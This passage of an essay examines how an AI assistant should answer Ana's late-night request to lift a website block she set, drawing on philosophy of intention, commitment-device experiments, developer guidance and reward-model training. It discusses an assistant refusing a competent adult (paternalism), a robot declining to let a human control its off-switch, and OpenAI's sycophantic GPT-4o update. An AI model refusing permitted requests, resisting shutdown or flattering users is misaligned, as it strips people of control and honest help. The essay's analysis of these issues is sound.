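
Bratman also suggests that McClennen's approach may suit artificial planners better than people. A designer can install whichever policy for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, without an exception for obvious cases, because the designer doesn't have to follow the policy. This argument is less convincing for an assistant that looks after someone else's plan. Ana has to live with the policy's results, and she can often see when they are bad.

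### Resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton gives special attention to resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand temptations they expect. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he argues that temptation often changes what a person thinks best as well as what she wants. By 23:00 Ana may sincerely believe that an episode would help her unwind and write better. An assistant that lifted the block whenever she believed this would fail her on exactly the nights she set the block up for.

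Holton therefore treats weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, rather than as acting against one's own judgement. Ana could be weak-willed even while doing what she thinks best at the time. Whether someone gives up a resolution too readily depends partly on what it was for. Someone who resolves to run every morning expects to be tempted to stay in a warm bed, so that temptation is a poor reason to skip a run. A sprained ankle is a good reason, because the resolution was not meant to cover running while injured.

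### What preference strengths leave out

Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable, given what the person now believes. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the stability of plans. An assistant that recorded only how strongly Ana wants each option would also leave out that stability.

Suppose the assistant scores sleep at 6 and an episode at 4 on Sunday, and on Wednesday the episode rises to 7. The assistant lifts the block, as it would for someone who had never made a plan. Adding a bonus of 2 to whatever the person planned would raise sleep to 8 and keep the block on. But on a worse evening the episode might score 9, and the assistant would lift the block when the temptation was strongest. The conference talk that Ana needs for tomorrow's section might also score only 7, because she isn't looking forward to it, and the assistant would keep it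 blocked.

A different bonus wouldn't solve the problem, because some kinds of reason should change a plan and others shouldn't, however strong they are. The assistant needs to record that Ana has decided, why, which temptations she expected, and what else depends on the decision.

### Private plans and promises

Ana can drop a private plan without anyone's permission, but only the person she made a promise to can release her from it. Suppose she has promised to send results by Thursday noon to Tom, a fellow student who needs them for a talk. If she tells the assistant on Wednesday night that she would rather watch television, it can help her write to Tom, but it shouldn't delete the promise from its record until he agrees to release her.

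People can also rely on a plan that nobody promised to carry out. Bratman points out that he will go further out of his way to meet someone for lunch if he knows they rarely reconsider such arrangements. If Ana often changes her plans, other people may stop making plans with her, and a record of what she wants tonight doesn't include this risk.

Any authority the assistant has to keep the block on comes from Ana. She has not made the assistant a promise, and it loses nothing if she sleeps badly, so it has no claim of its own to hold her to her word. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, describes assistants of this kind as acting under a standing mandate that the user can revoke. Ana could choose in advance how long a revocation takes. Without a delay the block would hardly work, but she must still be able to revoke it eventually,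 or the assistant would be in charge of her.

### Commitment in software

Computer scientists have tried to define commitment precisely enough to program it. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque say that an agent has a persistent goal p if it believes p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and will go on wanting this until it believes p is true or never can be. An agent with only such goals would be a fanatic, so Cohen and Levesque add a version in which it can also drop p when it stops believing some further condition q, such as its reason for wanting p.

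For Ana, p might be "the chapter is finished" and q might be "I want a career in research". The assistant should stop protecting the chapter once she has finished it, can no longer finish it, or has given up on research. Wanting to watch an episode doesn't meet any of these conditions. But the assistant can only check q if it knows what q is, and Ana never said what the block was for.

The definition also doesn't specify how often an agent should check. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear, and an agent scores points by reaching them. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents scored higher when the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time replanning. When the grid changed quickly,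 cautious agents scored higher because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or that a better one had appeared.

By this reasoning, the assistant could go two weeks without reconsidering the block, because Ana's weekday evenings are similar, but it should check her deadline whenever her supervisor writes. However, the simulated agents had no urges, so they lost only time by reconsidering. Ana may also reach a worse answer at 23:00 than at noon, which is another reason to wait until noon to reconsider.

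### Whether binding oneself works

Someone who expects temptation may want to restrict her later choices. Three field experiments in the Philippines tested whether people accept offers to do this and whether they benefit.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank that offered clients a savings account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so it offered little besides the restriction and encouragement to save for a particular purpose. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one.

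Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account that held their deposits for six months. Clients who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. The average client deposited 550 pesos, about 20% of a month's income. The researchers tested people again at 12 months, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. Two of the three researchers had ties to stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts.

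In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered some people a savings account with regular instalments. These clients chose their savings goal, their schedule, and a penalty they would pay to charity if they defaulted. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that worked with her, clients defaulted if they fell more than two deposits behind. She offered others a locked account like the one in the earlier savings experiment.

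| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Average effect of being offered it | What happened to those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 411 pesos more in the bank after a year | Half made no deposit after the first |
| Deposit against smoking (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass the 12-month test | 66% failed the six-month test and lost their deposits |
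| Instalment savings with a penalty (John) | 27% | 429 pesos more in the bank by the goal date | 55% defaulted |
| Locked savings account (John) | 42% | 148 pesos more in the bank by the goal date | 79% made no deposit after the first |

Clients offered the locked account saved more on average, but the evidence for a lasting effect is mixed. The gain of 411 pesos is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Ashraf and colleagues also had marketers encourage another group to save in their ordinary accounts. Compared with that group, the average gain was smaller and not significant, though clients offered the locked account were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings. A follow-up study, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, found that the effect had largely faded after two and a half years.

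The averages also don't show how many people the commitments failed to help. The defaulters in John's study paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage, and few had gained much in savings. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan. If bad luck had caused the defaults, they would probably have been more spread out over time. John suspects that many people chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Clients who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

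Similar failures are common in other commitment studies. In John's review of them, only 20% of people who placed commercial bets on their own weight loss won, and the average stake was $143. She cautions that someone can benefit from trying even if they miss the target. Giné and colleagues make the same point about smokers, several of whom said they had spent less on cigarettes before failing the test. The research centre J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

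Ana probably resembles the clients who were only partly aware of their problem. None of these experiments tested website blocks, but they suggest caution about adding a fine. If she has misjudged herself, she would lose sleep and also pay the fine. A delay is a safer way to strengthen the block, because she would lose little if it failed.

### Binding oneself to treatment

Psychiatric self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, have much more serious consequences. A person with an illness such as bipolar disorder writes one while she is well, to set out what should happen in a later episode. She may instruct clinicians to admit or treat her even if she refuses at the time. The main argument for such directives is that she knows from experience how an episode changes her judgement, and that she could lose her job, savings or marriage through what she does during one.

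One objection is that the person refusing treatment is there in the room, and it isn't obvious why something she wrote last year should overrule her. The usual reply is that she lacks the capacity to decide during the episode, meaning she can't understand or weigh the relevant information. If she still has that capacity, ignoring her refusal is much harder to justify.

Another objection is that she may have signed under pressure from her family or her doctors, or without being able to imagine what detention would be like. Even if she consented freely, she may have changed her mind since, so she needs a way to withdraw the directive while she is well. Someone also has to judge whether the episode she described has begun.

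The reply about capacity doesn't apply to Ana, because even when she is tired at 23:00 she can understand what a late night will do to her. Her assistant also isn't subject to the second opinions and appeals that can restrain a doctor. It therefore can't claim the authority that a directive might give a doctor. It can copy some of the safeguards by having Ana describe the situation in her own words, choose the terms without pressure, and change them whenever she is not in that situation.

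### A lapse or a change of mind

A person lapses when she departs from a plan she still endorses. If she departs from it because she no longer endorses it, she has changed her mind. Keeping the block on may help Ana if she is having a lapse, but it only gets in her way if she has changed her mind.

New reasons suggest a change of mind. If her supervisor has told her to cut the chapter, she has a reason she didn't have on Sunday. Tiredness isn't new, because she is tired on most weekday evenings. But people can find reasons for almost anything when tempted, and they can also change their minds by thinking harder about facts they already knew.

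The timing of a request also helps distinguish a lapse from a real change of mind. If Ana asks to end the block at 10:00 on a Saturday, she has nothing to gain from it for days, so a lapse is unlikely. A request at 23:00 on a Wednesday could be either, since people also rethink their goals late at night.

If she still wants to end the block when noon comes the next day, she has probably changed her mind. A delay is reasonable if she wants to end the block for good, because she loses one evening at most if she was right. It is less reasonable if her brother is free only tonight, because the opportunity will be gone by noon.

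The assistant should mainly consider whether she foresaw the request. Suppose she said on Sunday, "I'll be tired and I'll tell you it's only one episode." When she says this on Wednesday, she is giving the assistant the reason she told it to disregard. But if she asks for something she never considered on Sunday, such as a newly posted conference talk, Sunday's instruction gives the assistant little guidance.

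The evidence can conflict. If Ana says at 23:00 that she is leaving research and wants the block gone for good, her reason suggests a change of mind but the timing suggests a lapse. The assistant can leave the question open until the next day, when it will have better evidence.

### Goals that Ana can't judge yet

Sometimes a person doesn't know whether she endorses a goal because she is still learning to value it. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love music she doesn't yet enjoy. Callard argues that the student acts on reasons she knows she only partly understands. Ana may be learning to value research in this way. If so, being bored with her chapter on a Wednesday doesn't show that she has changed her mind.

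An assistant that dropped goals whenever a person stopped enjoying them would often do so before the person had time to grow into them. But someone unsuited to research would also be bored, and might spend years waiting to grow into it. The assistant can't tell from boredom alone which is true of Ana, though it would help to know whether she enjoys any part of the work more than she did a year ago.

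L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People can't know what some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are like until they have them, and these experiences also change what people care about. A person therefore can't decide whether to have such an experience by imagining how much she would value each outcome. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life would be like. Critics reply that she can still learn a good deal from other people's experience about how such choices turn out.

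In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to what a person values at different times. Suppose Ana now values a research career at 8 and teaching at 5. As a researcher she would value research at 6, and as a teacher she would value teaching at 9. If her present values get 60% of the weight and her future values get 40%, research scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 and teaching scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6. If the weights are reversed, research scores 6.8 and teaching 7.4.

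This makes the trade-off explicit, but the answer depends on the weights and on whether a score of 8 means the same to a researcher as to a teacher. The assistant has no good way to settle either question for her. It can suggest a small trial, such as teaching one course next term. Its help affects what she will later approve of, so it shouldn't treat that later approval as permission to push her towards a career now.

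### Terms for Ana's block

Most of the trouble on Wednesday comes from how little Ana said on Sunday. If she had spent three minutes on the block instead of ten seconds, she and the assistant could have agreed on terms like these:

- **Scope:** The block covers video sites on her laptop from 22:00 to 6:00, Monday to Friday. It doesn't cover video calls. Its purpose is to let her sleep before writing.
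- **Expiry:** The assistant asks after two weeks whether the block is helping. The block ends when she finishes the chapter, or after six weeks at the latest, and she has to renew it if she wants more.
- **Waiting period:** If she asks during blocked hours to end the block or change its terms, the assistant asks her again at noon and follows her answer. At other times it makes the change at once.
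- **Grounds for release:** The assistant opens what she needs for work due the next day, or for time with her family. She can also take one evening off a week for any reason, if she says so before 20:00.
- **Emergency exit:** If she says "emergency", the block comes off immediately, without questions or a penalty.

The waiting period applies to stricter terms as well as looser ones. Ana might be so annoyed with herself at 1:00 that she asks for a block on everything until the summer, and that request deserves a second look too. The evening off lets her rest without having to justify it, and the 20:00 limit means she decides before she faces the temptation.

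Both of the earlier Philippine experiments allowed for bad luck. People with locked savings accounts could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they provided documents, though nobody did so in the first six months. In the smoking experiment, people who had a good reason for missing their test got three more weeks to take it. Ana's assistant shouldn't ask for documents at 23:00, because wrongly refusing in an emergency could do far more harm than wrongly allowing an episode. Ana could abuse the emergency exception, but having to lie to her assistant to use it might put her off.

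### Wednesday at 23:00

Under these terms, the assistant would treat Ana's possible requests as follows:

| What Ana says | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| She is tired and wants one episode | It keeps the block on, because she foresaw this and didn't take the evening off before 20:00 |
| A conference has posted a talk that she needs for tomorrow's section | It opens the recording and leaves the other sites blocked |
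| Her brother wants to watch a film with her | It opens the site for the length of the film and takes her word for it |
| She no longer wants a research career, so the block should go | It keeps the block on tonight, asks her again at noon, and ends it if she still agrees |
| "Emergency" | It lifts the block at once |

The terms will sometimes give the wrong answer. Ana may have had a terrible day and need an evening's rest more than a good morning's writing, and not have known this by 20:00. She could also invent a call from her brother. If either happens often, the review after two weeks is a chance to change the terms, for instance by moving the limit to 22:00.

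But in the actual case, Ana never agreed to any of this. On Sunday she said nothing about waiting, exceptions or her reasons. If the assistant made her wait until noon, it would be enforcing its own rule and couldn't honestly tell her that she had chosen it. It can suggest on Thursday that they write some terms together.

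## Choosing whether to comply, ask, remind or refuse

If Ana and her assistant haven't agreed on terms, the assistant still has to respond on Wednesday at 23:00. It can lift the block, ask whether she means it, remind her of what happened after earlier late nights, or refuse until the morning. Any of these could turn out badly, because the assistant doesn't know whether her request is a lapse.

### A rule for when to interrupt

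Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, worked on a simpler version of this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, start scheduling the meeting, or ask whether she wanted help.

Each option has one value if the user wants to schedule something and another if she doesn't. Horvitz's rule is to weight these values by their probabilities and choose the option with the highest average. The program should do nothing when the probability that she wants to schedule something is low, act when it is high, and ask when it is in between. The size of this middle range depends on the options' values, so the program should ask less often if a question would interrupt someone who is concentrating.

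### Ana's request in numbers

The same method works for Ana. Let p be the probability that her request is a lapse, meaning she still endorses the block; otherwise, she endorses lifting it. The values below are invented.

| | She endorses the request | It is a lapse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | −6 | 2 − 8p |
| Refuse | −4 | 3 | 7p − 4 |
| Ask, then follow a reliable answer | 1 | 2 | 1 + p |

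If the request is a lapse and the assistant complies, Ana loses sleep and a morning's writing. If she endorses the request and the assistant refuses, she loses the evening and will also resent being locked out of websites on her own laptop. Asking her a question counts as a loss of 1 because it interrupts her, but a reliable answer lets the assistant choose the better option in either case.

If the assistant can't ask, it should comply when p is below 0.4 and refuse when p is above 0.4. The threshold is below one half because wrongly complying loses 9 points compared with refusing, while wrongly refusing loses only 6 compared with complying. If the assistant can ask, it should do so unless it is already fairly sure, because asking is better than complying when 1 + p > 2 − 8p (p above 0.11) and better than refusing when 1 + p > 7p − 4 (p below 0.83).

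These results depend on the values. If Ana had nothing to do on Thursday morning, the loss from complying with a lapse might be 2 instead of 6, and the threshold between complying and refusing would rise from 0.4 to 0.55. The calculation also can't show that the values are right. Scoring a lapse as a loss assumes that Ana's considered view counts for more toward her welfare than what she wants at 23:00.

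The assistant also needs to estimate p. In the earlier example, Ana said that she needed a conference talk, which raised the probability of a change in her circumstances to 84%. If every other explanation counts as a lapse, p is 0.16, so complying is worth 0.7 and refusing −2.9. But if she has learned that mentioning her chapter gets the block lifted, p is still 0.54 after the same reply, so complying is worth −2.3 and refusing −0.2.

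### When her answer is part of the problem

Asking does well in the table because Ana's answer is assumed to be reliable. Suppose instead that when she is tempted, she says "yes, I mean it" whether or not she still endorses the block. Asking then loses 1 point and the assistant learns nothing from her answer, so the best choice again switches from complying to refusing at p = 0.4.

A partly reliable answer can still be useful. Suppose Ana always says "yes" when she endorses her request, but also says it in half of her lapses. Asking is then the best option only when p is between 0.22 and 0.48. If she says "yes" in more than about 72% of her lapses, asking is never the best option, whatever the value of p.

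On Holton's account of temptation, she may sincerely believe at that moment that an episode would do her good. Asking her again five minutes later would probably get the same answer.

This distinguishes serving a person's goals over time from most other problems of finding out what she wants. If Ana asks for a train to Newport and the assistant doesn't know which Newport she means, it can ask, because she knows. On Wednesday night, the assistant is unsure whether to rely on Ana, the person it would normally ask.

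A well-known approach to alignment depends on the human to be a good source of information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) introduced what researchers now call assistance games, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The robot therefore benefits from watching her and accepting guidance, and she benefits from teaching it.

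*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same researchers, applies this idea to shutting a robot down. The robot can take an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she allows the action exactly when U is positive, letting her decide is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the robot could get by deciding for itself.

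Asking Ana a question that she answers reliably works the same way. But the argument is weaker if the human makes mistakes, and a robot that is confident she will choose badly may have no reason to let her control the switch. Similarly, an assistant that had learned not to believe Ana at 23:00 might keep the block on even if she said there was an emergency. It would therefore be safer for designers to include an emergency override that doesn't depend on the assistant's calculation.

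### Asking earlier

The assistant could ask when Ana isn't tempted. At 20:00 she knows what sort of day she has had but isn't yet choosing between bed and a video, so her answer is more likely to reflect what she would endorse. Asking every evening would be tiresome, though. One question on Sunday could cover the 30 or so weeknights before her deadline, and the penalty for asking would still be 1 point in total, or about 0.03 per night.

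The assistant can also ask Ana in advance which requests she would count as lapses and what it should do about them. This is more useful than trying to guess whether a particular request is a lapse. The release terms described earlier record such answers, but they count for less on a night she didn't foresee.

### Offering a reminder

A reminder gives Ana information and leaves the decision to her. For example, the assistant could tell her that after her last two late nights she didn't open the chapter until 11:00, and offer to lift the block if she still wants it lifted.

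Suppose that reminding Ana lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5, leads her to drop the request in a third of her lapses, and never deters her when she endorses the request. The average value of a reminder is 1.5 − 5p, which is better than complying straight away when p is above 0.17 and better than refusing when p is below 0.46. A reminder can be useful even when a question would be worthless, because it doesn't rely on Ana to say whether she is having a lapse.

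The one-third figure is invented. The real figure is probably higher if her problem is poor foresight than if it is present bias. She may also stop reading the reminders after a week or two.

Even a true reminder can mislead. If Ana wrote well after one late night and badly after two others, an assistant that mentioned only the bad mornings would be manipulating her.

### Two prototypes built on Tempo

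Sapkota and colleagues built two prototypes that use Tempo's hierarchy of goals to give advice. They demonstrated both on the first author's own data.

One prototype is a proactive assistant, which makes suggestions without being asked. Late one night, while finishing some research work, the first author was looking at a service for monitoring family members' health and safety. A baseline system without the hierarchy suggested comparing products or bookmarking the features for later. The prototype linked the browsing to the author's striving to stay close to family and home culture, and identified a PhD deadline that competed with it. It suggested setting aside 30 minutes before the next assignment to finish evaluating the service and send the author's parents an update.

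Sapkota and colleagues consider the baseline suggestion myopic. The prototype's suggestion shows more understanding of why the author was browsing, but it isn't obviously better advice, since bookmarking a page takes a few seconds and leaves the evening free for the deadline. Sapkota and colleagues don't report whether the author followed either suggestion or was glad to receive it.

The other prototype is a coach based on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. At the start of each conversation, it looks for strivings that are gaining or losing momentum and opens with evidence from the person's behaviour. Shortly before a conference deadline, it told the first author that research was gaining momentum while time for meaningful relationships was declining. When the author mentioned feeling stressed, the coach pointed to a pattern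 of working late that made the author feel more isolated. It then suggested calling someone at home for 15 minutes before the usual late-night food order.

This suggestion has merit because it is small, fits an existing habit, and doesn't require the author to give up the deadline. But Tempo monitors only what happens on a computer screen, so it could mistake a week of long phone calls to family for a week of neglect. The coach would have done better to ask whether the author had been in touch with anyone at home.

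The study with 14 participants tested Tempo's inferences and editing tools, but not these prototypes. The examples show that the system can produce plausible advice for one of its designers, but not how often its advice would be wrong or unwelcome for anyone else. Both prototypes only give advice, so neither tests how the system would choose whether to refuse a direct request.

### What developers ask of their models

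Some AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution*, which applies to its general-access Claude models. OpenAI announced a new version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

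Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the previous one and quotes several of its passages. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI defines each value. The two companies' guidance compares as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate requests | Interpret them neither too literally nor too liberally | Go beyond literal instructions and consider more than what the user wants immediately |
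| Deeper goals | Look for the motive behind a request, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants | Consider what the user might think with more information or time, without deciding for them |
| Autonomy | Respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives; raise concerns where appropriate | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Wellbeing | Give appropriate weight to long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests, without being paternalistic | Attend to the circumstances of the people affected, as part of care |

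Both companies say a model should not simply do what the user literally asks, but they also warn against the model deciding what the user really wants and acting on that.

They differ more on wellbeing. Anthropic explicitly asks Claude to consider the user's long-term flourishing, and to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in the user's interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their programming. This test depends on the person's own goals, but Claude still has to predict what they would endorse.

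OpenAI puts more emphasis on helping people reflect. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

That rule conflicts with the calculation for Ana. At p = 0.9, refusing has an expected value of 2.3 and complying has one of −5.2, so an assistant that maximised expected value would refuse. If it refused only because it predicted that she would regret the video, it would be doing what OpenAI tells its models not to do. But Ana did decide on Sunday to block the sites, and the rule is less helpful when the model has to choose between two actual decisions that conflict.

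Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The email example seems to be one of the obvious ones, since checking takes a few seconds and the user can still send the email afterwards. It would be closer to Ana's situation if the user had asked the model the day before not to let any angry emails out, and now insisted on sending one.

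A more useful example for Ana's assistant comes from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which describes a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may take account of priorities they have mentioned before, such as predictable hours, but it has to make these assumptions visible and let the person correct them. Ana's assistant has only inferred that the block protects her chapter, so it should tell her that this is a guess.

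Anthropic generally prefers to train good judgement rather than strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it accepts that rules make more sense in some cases, such as when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Ana's block is a small example, because she has a reason to think of better excuses if the assistant judges each request on its merits. A rule she agreed to in advance gives her less to argue about.

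Neither document reliably describes what the models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, and Infobae reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a competent adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something or stop them from doing it. Refusing Ana's request seems to clearly violate this principle. She is an adult using her own laptop, watching an episode won't hurt anyone else, and she has said what she wants.

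The objection applies even if the assistant is right about her. Suppose a friend hides Ana's laptop charger because he correctly predicts that she will regret staying up. She could be grateful for the sleep and still be angry with him, because how she spent the evening was her decision. The calculation subtracts a few points for her loss of control, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, and that is the wrong way to count it if she has a right to decide.

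The assistant's doubts about her answer make this worse. If it discounts her "yes" because tempted people tend to say "yes", she may have no way to convince it. It could interpret a calm explanation as a rationalisation and an irritated one as a sign of temptation, even if it were completely wrong about her.

A company would also be making this decision for many people. At p = 0.6, the calculation favours refusing, by 0.2 to −2.8. But if the assistant refused a million requests at that probability, and its estimates were accurate, 400,000 of them would come from people who endorsed what they were asking for. People would soon complain to a friend who interfered that often, while the company might see only that its users were going to bed earlier on average.

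#### The user's own ends

One reply is that the assistant is helping Ana achieve her own goals, not imposing a view about television or bedtimes. She wants to finish the chapter, and she set up the block herself.

This answers the complaint that the assistant is imposing someone else's values. But resting tonight is also one of Ana's goals, and the dispute is about who decides between her goals. The reply also depends on the assistant having understood those goals correctly. If the assistant is wrong about the purpose of the block, it will be enforcing a goal she doesn't have.

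#### Prior consent

The assistant has a better reply if Ana agreed in advance that it could refuse. Suppose she had told it on Sunday, "If I ask you late at night to lift the block, don't." It would then be following her instruction by refusing, rather than overruling her.

Such consent needs the same safeguards as a self-binding directive, and general permission isn't enough. If Ana accepted a company's terms of service last year, that doesn't mean she agreed to let its assistant decide when she goes to bed.

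In the actual case, Ana asked only for the sites to be blocked, so her consent to being refused is doubtful.

#### Easy override

The assistant could also let Ana override its refusal, for example by typing a sentence or waiting ten minutes. The refusal would then only delay her briefly, and the decision would remain hers.

But Ana can also override the refusal during a lapse. A harder override would stop more lapses but would also be more of a nuisance on nights when she meant what she said. An easy override seems right for a video, because she is unlikely to lose more than a morning's writing. For a decision that could do her much more harm, such as transferring all of her savings late at night, she might reasonably agree in advance to a longer delay.

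#### Obedience isn't neutral

Defenders of intervention can also point out that Ana's choice is already influenced by video services, which work hard to keep people watching. Anthropic observes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. An assistant that always follows the latest request gives such a service the advantage whenever Ana is tired.

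This is a good reason to offer her help and to make blocks and reminders easy to set up, but it isn't enough to justify refusing her, because she may understand what the video service is doing and still want to watch.

For the actual Wednesday, these replies support a reminder and an easy override, but not a firm refusal. The assistant should mention the block and her recent mornings, ask once whether anything has changed, and lift the block if she still wants it lifted. Sometimes this will leave her worse off. If she had agreed on Sunday to a waiting period, the assistant would be justified in enforcing it.

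### What the developer owes Ana

The assistant can't compensate Ana if it handles her request badly, and it didn't design its own training. Lange (2026) argues that the developer of an AI assistant owes its users fiduciary duties. The law places these duties on people such as trustees and lawyers, who have power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit.

The usual grounds for such duties apply fairly well here. Ana has given the assistant access to her calendar and documents, and she relies on it to use its discretion. The developer knows far more than she does about how the assistant works, and she can't easily check whether it is acting in her interest.

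A fiduciary has a duty of care, which requires competence, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids profiting at the other person's expense. The duty of loyalty would matter most for an assistant whose developer also earned money when people watched videos. Google, for example, develops AI assistants and owns YouTube. If such a developer added 1 point to the score for complying because of the extra viewing, the threshold for refusing would rise from 0.40 to 0.47. When p fell between these figures, the assistant would comply even though refusing was better for Ana, and she could not tell this from its behaviour that night.

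The legal scholar Jack Balkin made a similar proposal for online platforms in 2016, arguing that companies holding sensitive information about their users should have fiduciary duties towards them. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe such duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes money by keeping people's attention, the two sets of duties will often conflict. The same problem would arise for AI developers, unless the law made clear that the duty to users came first.

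A fiduciary duty also doesn't determine whether the assistant should refuse Ana. A trustee may have to protect a beneficiary's interests against her wishes, while an American lawyer must generally follow a client's decisions about the objectives of a case, even if he thinks them unwise. A developer that modelled its duties on a trustee's might build an assistant that refused too often. The lawyer's duties are the better model for Ana, who is a competent adult and can be told what she is likely to lose by her choice.

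The duty would be hardest to fulfil if somebody else was paying for the assistant. Anthropic generally lets operators, the businesses that build services on its models, restrict what the models do for users if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, although operators cannot override some protections for users. Suppose Ana's university, as the operator, told the assistant to block video sites for all doctoral students after 22:00. A developer with a fiduciary duty to Ana would have to consider whether the block served her, even though the university was its customer.

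## Training an assistant on more than immediate approval

A developer who wants Ana's assistant to mention her recent mornings before lifting the block has to train the assistant to do that. Training relies heavily on ratings of the assistant's replies, and people usually give them before they know how the help turned out.

### How an assistant learns from ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, and then:

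1. The model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models.
2. It receives a prompt and writes responses of its own.
3. Several reward signals score each response. They cover whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

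The last three steps then repeat with new prompts. People can't score every response, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. It gives each response a score r, and the usual formula is:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The assistant can then learn from these predictions, but they are only as good as the ratings used to train the reward model.

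Suppose one version of Ana's assistant lifts the block at once, and another first reminds her of her recent mornings. Right after each reply, she rates the first 5 out of 5 and the second 3. On Thursday morning she might have given them 2 and 4, but training on the immediate ratings would still make the first response more likely.

At 23:01 Ana knows whether she got the video and whether the assistant annoyed her. She can only guess how well she will write in the morning, and she knows almost nothing about how tonight will affect her career. Her rating is therefore good evidence about her short-term goal, weaker evidence about the chapter, and hardly any evidence about her long-term goals. This doesn't matter for a request like correcting a reference, because she can see at once whether the assistant has done it.

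*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' wellbeing, makes a similar point about whole conversations. Wellbeing changes slowly and is hard to observe, so developers train on plentiful signals such as engagement. If each turn earns its own reward, the model earns more reward by staying agreeable and keeping the conversation going than by suggesting that the user stop.

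### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew a model partly because of this problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, tending to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

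The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers such ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

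OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a related reason. Before the release, the company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. The users seemed to like the update, but these measures couldn't show whether they liked it because it was sycophantic. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

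In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

### When more use means less benefit

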